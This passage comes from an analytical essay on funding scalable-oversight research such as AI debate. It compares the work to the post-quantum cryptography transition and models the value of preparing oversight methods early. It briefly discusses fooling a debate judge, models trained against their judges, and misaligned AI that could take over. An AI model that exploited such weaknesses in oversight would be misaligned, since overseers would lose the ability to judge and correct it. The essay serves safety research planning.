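These commitments fit naturally in published safety frameworks, where developers say which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, rather than by how often raters misjudge its work. A model could stay below every such threshold while raters missed half the flaws in its code. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a funder should check whether the current version specifies a rater error rate, a responsible person and a deadline for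 acting.

### Paying for slower training

Even a developer with a good trigger may not act on it if the new method would make it fall behind its competitors. Irving thinks companies could accept a slowdown of 2 to 10 times during a pause. He uses that range to illustrate a slowdown that is significant but not fatal, and it does not come from measuring debate or any other protocol.

A method that is ten times slower doesn't have to make the whole project ten times slower. If the developer uses it for only a share *s* of its development work, and that share takes *m* times as long, the total time grows by a factor of

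1 + s × (m − 1)

| Share of work using the slower method | Total time if it is 2 times slower | Total time if it is 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as long | 1.45 times as long |
| 20% | 1.2 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| 50% | 1.5 times as long | 5.5 times as long |

If a model would otherwise take six months to build, using a method that is ten times slower on 5% of the work adds about 2.7 months. Using it on half the work adds more than two years, which no company in a close race would accept voluntarily. Developers should therefore use slow methods only on the tasks where raters are failing, which is another reason to measure raters' error rates task by task. They can also avoid some of the delay by buying more computing power, if the extra work can run in parallel.

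Researchers could greatly increase adoption by making existing methods faster. At a 5% share, cutting the slowdown from tenfold to fivefold reduces the added time from 2.7 months to 1.2. The finding that a single critique gives most of debate's benefit is valuable for this reason, even though it doesn't improve the judge's accuracy.

Competition also makes it hard for one company to go first. Irving says even a little government pressure to coordinate could be decisive if safe methods turn out to be slower. He thinks agreement from fewer than ten people, including company chief executives, a few national leaders and possibly people in China, would be enough to slow AI development. A company that slowed down alone might bring the others closer to agreeing, but Irving says no chief executive wants to hear that argument.

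### A comparison with post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem and are further along with it. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, because it uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine, but researchers started developing replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, long before they were needed. The US standards institute NIST invited proposals in 2016 and finished its first standards in August 2024.

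On 2 December 2026, NSA, the US agency responsible for making and breaking codes, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Eight large technology companies backed them the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and recommended moving to the NIST standards.

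The clearest benefit of the early work was the time it saved in reaching that agreement. NIST had already taken about eight years to choose and finish the standards, so rival companies could now name the same replacement within a day.

Some of the switch had also already happened. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began preparing in 2019 and turned on post-quantum encryption for all of them in 2022, two years before the standards were final. The encryption covered over 65% of the traffic people sent to Cloudflare by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) and 73% by December (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026).

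Slow adoption of stronger encryption has had effects that nobody can undo. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Anything they recorded under the old encryption will stay vulnerable even after its owners upgrade. Training a model on poor judgments of its outputs could also have lasting effects, if the flawed model helped to train its successors before anyone noticed.

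Adoption has also been very uneven. Cloudflare's 73% covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. In September, only about 15% of the servers behind its customers' websites used the new encryption, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts traffic and the second counts each server once, however busy it is. Still, a funder who saw only the 73% would think the job was much closer to finished than it is.

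Websites still need new certificates, which prove that a visitor has reached the real site, and this is the harder half of the switch. Cloudflare said in April that upgrading them would take years because so many systems depend on one another. In December Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its date for finishing the whole switch from 2029 to 2027. If it meets that date, the switch will have taken at least eight years at a company that started early and wanted to do it. The one-year guess for integrating debate may therefore be optimistic, although an AI developer controls its own training process and doesn't have to wait for millions of website owners.

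Governments have used fixed dates to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Fixed dates suit this problem because a rival might build a quantum computer in secret, so waiting for a clear sign of danger could mean acting too late. Waiting for a clear sign could also mean acting too late on hard fuzzy tasks in AI oversight, so fixed dates suit them too.

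A method prepared early can also turn out to be weaker than it looked. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind two of the NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs a quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption much more easily. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

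The cryptographers also recommend combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. AI developers could likewise prepare two protocols with different weaknesses and build their training process so that the part that judges answers is easy to swap. Otherwise, a developer that has spent years fitting everything around one form of debate might keep using it after somebody finds a way to beat it.

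The comparison with cryptography is weakest on testing. Cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker has to do and estimate how much computation it would take. The group published its assessment of Anthropic's attack two weeks after receiving it. Nobody could assess a new way of fooling a debate judge in the same way, because its danger depends on how people and future models behave.

Another difference is that people browsing the web don't notice post-quantum encryption, whereas an AI developer would certainly notice if an oversight method made training take several times as long. Governments could still use their purchasing power, as the United States has with encryption, by buying only from AI developers whose oversight methods meet a standard. But somebody would first have to write that standard, specifying what a protocol must achieve, on which tasks, and how to test it. That work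 could start now with code and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check.

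## Calculating what preparation is worth

Economists have a theory for deciding whether to act now or wait to learn more when some of the choices are hard to undo. It can support either preparing oversight methods early or keeping the money until the need is clearer.

### What option theory says about waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the development can't be reversed. If people will later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has extra value, because they can still act on what they learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner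 doesn't mind risk.

This supports preparation, since a developer with a tested protocol can still change how it judges its models when the need becomes clear. But money spent on research also cannot be recovered. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, apply the theory to companies' spending and stress the value of waiting for better information.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory now is worth $300, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

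The two arguments favor opposite choices, and *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) combines them in one calculation. A government can pay $2 billion now to stop some pollution, or wait ten years and see how much damage the pollution does. If 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year, waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% disappears each year, acting now is better by $162 million, because more of the damage is permanent.

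Greater uncertainty about the damage can favour waiting. When Pindyck moves the high and low estimates further apart without changing their average, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The government saves more by having waited if the damage turns out to be low, and it can still act in year ten if the damage is high. An AI developer who waits might not be able to act in time. If a method takes three years to build and the warning comes one year before it is needed, a developer who waits for the warning won't have the method ready.

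The value of preparing now also depends on whether the funder would learn anything by waiting. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) distinguishes costs that change whatever the investor does from costs that the investor can discover only by doing the work. Suppose a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year it is equally likely to cost $2 or $4. Starting now earns $0.20, while waiting earns $0.60 on average, because the funder can drop the project if the cost rises. Oversight research is partly like this, because AI may soon make it much cheaper.

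Now suppose a project pays $2.80 and its first stage costs $1. Half the time that stage finishes the job, and otherwise a second stage costs another $4. Always finishing would cost $3 on average, a loss of $0.20, but an investor who can stop after the first stage gains $0.40 on average by starting. The investor has to complete the first stage to learn whether the second is necessary. Similarly, researchers have to try a protocol to learn whether it holds up when a model trains against the judge. A funder should therefore pay early for the stages that could reveal a fatal problem, and keep the right to stop.

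### A formula for the gain

The value of preparing a method depends on five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that developers will need it, because raters have fallen behind on work that matters.
- *a* is the chance that developers would use a working method if they had one.
- *x* is the chance that a method prepared in advance is ready in time and works.
- *y* is the same chance for a method that people or AI invent after the need becomes clear.
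- *L* is the loss that a working method would avoid.

Without preparation, the developer has only the late method, which avoids an expected loss of q × a × y × L. Preparation gives it a second chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, at least one works with probability x + y − xy. Subtracting y leaves what preparation adds:

added value = q × a × x × (1 − y) × L

If both methods fail for the same reasons, the less promising one works only when the other does too. The chance that at least one works is then just the larger of x and y, so

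added value = q × a × max(x − y, 0) × L

As an illustration, take q = 0.8, a = 0.5, x = 0.15 and y = 0.12, though nobody has measured these values. The value of q is high because raters have already fallen behind on some work, and a is moderate because companies have adopted AI judges but apparently not debate. For x, suppose the prepared method has a 50% chance of being ready and a 30% chance of working on models stronger than those its designers had. For y, suppose the late method has a 30% chance of being ready but a 40% chance of working, because its designers can test it on the models it must oversee.

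Preparation raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 5.3 percentage points if the methods fail independently, but by only 1.2 points if they fail for the same reasons.

### Why shared obstacles matter so much

Preparation helps only in futures where the prepared method works and the late one doesn't. Out of 1,000 futures, the prepared method works in 150. If the methods are independent, the late one also works in 18 of those, which leaves 132 where preparation could make a difference. If they fail for the same reasons, the late one works in 120 of the 150, which leaves only 30. Developers need a method and are willing to use it in 40% of futures, so preparation avoids the loss in about 53 futures if the methods are independent and 12 if they fail for the same reasons.

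Some obstacles would stop both a method prepared early and one developed late. If the problem of obfuscated arguments has no solution, a team that starts debate research late will run into it too. Other causes of failure would affect only one of the methods. The prepared method might fail because its designers guessed wrong about future models, and the late one because its designers ran out of time.

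Most real cases lie somewhere between the two formulas. Let *s* be the chance that the shared obstacles have a solution that researchers can find. If they don't, neither method works. If they do, the methods succeed or fail independently. Preparation then adds

q × a × x × (1 − y ÷ s) × L

| Chance that the shared obstacles have a solution (s) | Increase in the chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
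| 100% | 5.3 points |
| 50% | 4.6 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 2.4 points |
| 15% | 1.2 points |

The table keeps x and y fixed, so s can't be lower than 15%. At 100% the formula matches the independent case, and at 15% it matches the case where both methods fail for the same reasons. Preparation keeps most of its value when the methods share some obstacles, even if s is 50%. Its value falls sharply when nearly all the doubt is about shared obstacles, because a late team would then probably succeed wherever the early team did.

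A funder can therefore do better with a less promising method whose weaknesses differ from the late method's. A prepared method with only an 8% chance of working adds 2.8 points if it is independent of the late one, more than twice what the 15% method adds when it shares all the late method's weaknesses.

### Comparing the gain with a $160 million grant

In 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, Irving's organisation. The grant covers several research areas, including scalable oversight, and includes a small budget for grants to others. It is therefore a guide to what a serious research effort costs, but not to the cost of preparing debate alone.

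The break-even loss is the cost of preparation divided by how much preparation increases the chance of avoiding the loss. Preparation is worth paying for if the loss would be larger than this. With the illustrative inputs, the break-even loss is about $3 billion if the methods fail independently and $13 billion if they fail for the same reasons. At an illustrative $10 million per life, those losses are equivalent to roughly 300 and 1,300 deaths.

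The loss, L, has to be an average over all the cases where developers need the method. If a failure of human rating does no lasting harm in 99 cases out of 100 and causes a $1 trillion disaster in the other, L is $10 billion. That would justify the grant if the methods are independent, but not if they share every weakness. Someone who thinks the disaster could kill everyone will find the $160 million trivial either way, and should worry more about whether the research helps at all and whether something else would help more.

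If oversight took only a fifth of the grant, $32 million, and produced the same gain, the break-even losses would fall to $0.6 billion and $2.7 billion. But the other research may be necessary too. Resolution points out that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe outcomes, and hopes that research on how models learn will show which outcomes are reachable.

A funder could also keep the $160 million and spend it on a late method if the need arises. In the illustrative case, there is a 20% chance that the need never arises, so waiting saves $32 million on average. Spending early instead raises the chance of avoiding the loss by q × a × (x − y), or 1.2 percentage points, because the prepared method replaces the late one. Spending early is therefore better if the loss is above about $2.7 billion. If the late method is at least as likely to work as the prepared one, waiting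 is better however large the loss is.

Paying in stages can reduce the cost much more. If there is a 20% chance that the shared obstacles have a solution, preparation adds 2.4 points, and paying the full $160 million at the start gives a break-even loss of $6.7 billion. If the first $30 million would reveal whether a solution exists, and the funder pays the other $130 million only if it does, the average cost falls to $56 million and the break-even loss to $2.3 billion. Real research would give a less certain answer, so the saving would be smaller.

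Coefficient Giving split its grant to Resolution into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Those conditions help avoid giving Resolution money it can't use. A condition tied to research results, such as progress on obfuscated arguments, would also limit spending on a method that no longer looks promising.

### Which inputs change the decision

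The table changes one illustrative input at a time and shows the break-even loss for $160 million.

| Change | Methods independent | Methods fail for the same reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Need less likely (q = 0.4) | $6.1 billion | $26.7 billion |
| Need certain (q = 1) | $2.4 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Use unlikely (a = 0.1) | $15.2 billion | $66.7 billion |
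| Use very likely (a = 0.9) | $1.7 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Prepared method worse (x = 0.05) | $9.1 billion | Never worth it |
| Prepared method better (x = 0.3) | $1.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Late method worse (y = 0.02) | $2.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Late method better (y = 0.5) | $5.3 billion | Never worth it |

For a funder who expects a loss of $10 billion, preparation is worth paying for in every row except the one where developers probably wouldn't use the method, if the methods are independent. If the methods fail for the same reasons, preparation isn't worth paying for with the original inputs, and making it certain that raters will fall behind doesn't change that. Preparation would be worth paying for if the prepared method were better, the late method were worse, or developers were much more likely to use the prepared method.

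If the loss is $1 trillion, preparation is worth it in every row except the two marked "never". The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the prepared method could work when the late one fails. Evidence about what AI researchers can invent at short notice is therefore especially valuable. If the researchers raise y from 0.12 to 0.15, preparation loses all its value if both methods fail for the same reasons, but less than 4% of it if they fail independently.

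The formula treats the chance of use, a, as fixed, but preparation could raise it, for example by making a method cheap enough to run during normal training. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 for both methods increases the total gain from 5.3 to 7.3 points if the methods are independent, and from 1.2 to 2.4 points if they fail for the same reasons. When a late method would probably do the same job, persuading developers to use whichever method works can be worth as much as having one early.

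### Benefits and costs outside the formula

**Preparation may bring some benefits before it is needed.** For example, companies that already train on AI judges' verdicts might benefit from debate now. If this early use were worth $100 million (an invented figure), the net cost would fall to $60 million, and the break-even losses would fall to $1.1 billion and $5 billion.

**A method that seems to work but doesn't could do harm.** In the illustrative case, the prepared method fails 85% of the time. Suppose one failure in ten goes unnoticed and leads the developer to drop another precaution, such as delaying a release, that would have avoided the loss half the time. Dropping the precaution would then cause a loss in 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 4.3%, of the cases where developers need and use a method. Multiplying by q and a gives an overall increase in the chance of loss of 1.7 percentage points.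 After subtracting this, preparation would still be worth 3.6 points if the methods are independent, but would do more harm than good if they fail for the same reasons.

Better testing would fix this because developers would catch more of the failures, whereas wider use would multiply the harm along with the benefit. The comparison may also undervalue preparation, because a method rushed out later could create false confidence too, and its designers would have had less time to find its faults.

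Research that finds only obstacles can be useful for the same reason. Resolution plans to look for evidence that alignment is difficult as well as for solutions, and says it is staying independent of AI companies partly so that it is free to raise the alarm. If evidence of a flaw stopped a developer from relying on a broken protocol, it could prevent a large loss even if the research produced no working method.

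**Better oversight can also make AI more capable.** *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that people should train AI only for tasks they can judge without AI help, which would rule out building an AI chief executive, for example. On that view, research that lets developers train AI on harder tasks is mostly capabilities research. A commenter replies that a model clever enough to run a company is dangerous whatever job it is trained for, so it would be better to stop people building such models. The post's author answers that restricting training tasks and restricting models would probably succeed or fail together.

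If the research makes developers more likely to train AI on work nobody can judge, q rises. If both methods fail for the same reasons, a rise of about 1.3 percentage points would cancel the whole gain, because developers would usually still have no working method they were willing to use. If they fail independently, it would take a rise of about 6 points. A proof about debate seems unlikely to raise q that much. A technique that greatly improved training on hard fuzzy tasks might, because companies would have a strong commercial reason to use it.

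**The same researchers could do other work.** Resolution says there are too few experienced researchers to start new alignment teams, and its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If those people could reduce the chance of the loss by 2 percentage points in other jobs, moving them to oversight would be worthwhile if their work there reduced it by 5.3 points, but not if it reduced it by only 1.2.

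This cost could be much larger than the dollar figures suggest. Resolution expects a lot of new money for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. If money becomes plentiful and experienced researchers stay scarce, funders should compare projects mainly by what they achieve per researcher.

### Which work should come early

A funder convinced that preparation is worthwhile still has to decide what to pay for first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that because people see distant risks less clearly, someone who works on a specific solution decades early may choose the wrong problem or do by hand what later tools will make easy. Ord thought it plausible that such early research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

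Ord gave several reasons to do other kinds of work early. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before it has used most of its resources. Training people and improving organisations sooner leaves more time to benefit from the results, and recruitment can multiply the amount of later work. Some research takes time however many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered, because examples from business suggested delays of only a couple of years.

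*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) also gives a reason to do specific research early. If AI arrives soon, people will have had little time to work on safety, so each extra piece of work will matter more. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the benefit of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work people will do on it. An extra $1 million then helps ten times as much on a problem that will receive $100 million as on one that will receive $1 billion.

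Cotton-Barratt compares work for a future in which AI arrives soon with work for one in which it arrives later:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here *p* is the chance of each future, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will do if that future happens. "Soon" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as one aimed at later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

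Those numbers came from only five to eight people, who disagreed a lot. Combining the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later. In that model, later-focused work was about one and a half times as valuable, because it has longer to grow. The true answer probably lies between the two models, so a funder shouldn't put all its money into preparing for either future.

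Ord accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument in a note to the 2014 essay. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, and about a one in five chance of such AI within five years. That makes "soon" a quarter as likely as "later", close to the 2015 ratio of 0.22. If the other two median ratios still held, which is a big assumption, soon-focused work would again be three to four times as valuable.

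Ord also warns that people who already work on AI safety may be hedging too much against AI arriving early. A project that takes five years to produce results loses only about 20% of its expected value because it might come too late. Under the same forecast, a method that takes nine years would keep between 50% and 80% of its value. On Irving's timeline of two to three years, the nine-year method would probably be worth very little.

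For oversight methods, the reasoning about early AI supports integrating AI-written critiques and simple forms of debate now, and testing them on people. If the warning comes soon, nobody will have time to do that work later. A funder should be willing to pay for it even if ten years of warning seems more likely.

Studies that could reveal an obstacle shared by every current method should also come early, because they can redirect all later funding. If researchers found, for example, that most real safety arguments are too fragile for any known form of debate, a funder could stop paying for new variants of debate, which could save far more than the study cost.

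Theoretical work on obfuscated arguments is a good candidate for early funding because its steps are hard to do in parallel. Five years passed between the discovery of the problem and a proposed way round it. That is longer than the delays in Ord's business examples, though a larger group might have been faster. Tuning a protocol for a particular model can wait, because nearsightedness wastes the most effort there.

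Training new researchers takes years to produce results, so it helps mainly if advanced AI arrives later. It could still be a good investment because there are so few experienced researchers. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship, so a funder who wants more oversight researchers in 2031 would have to pay somebody else to train them.
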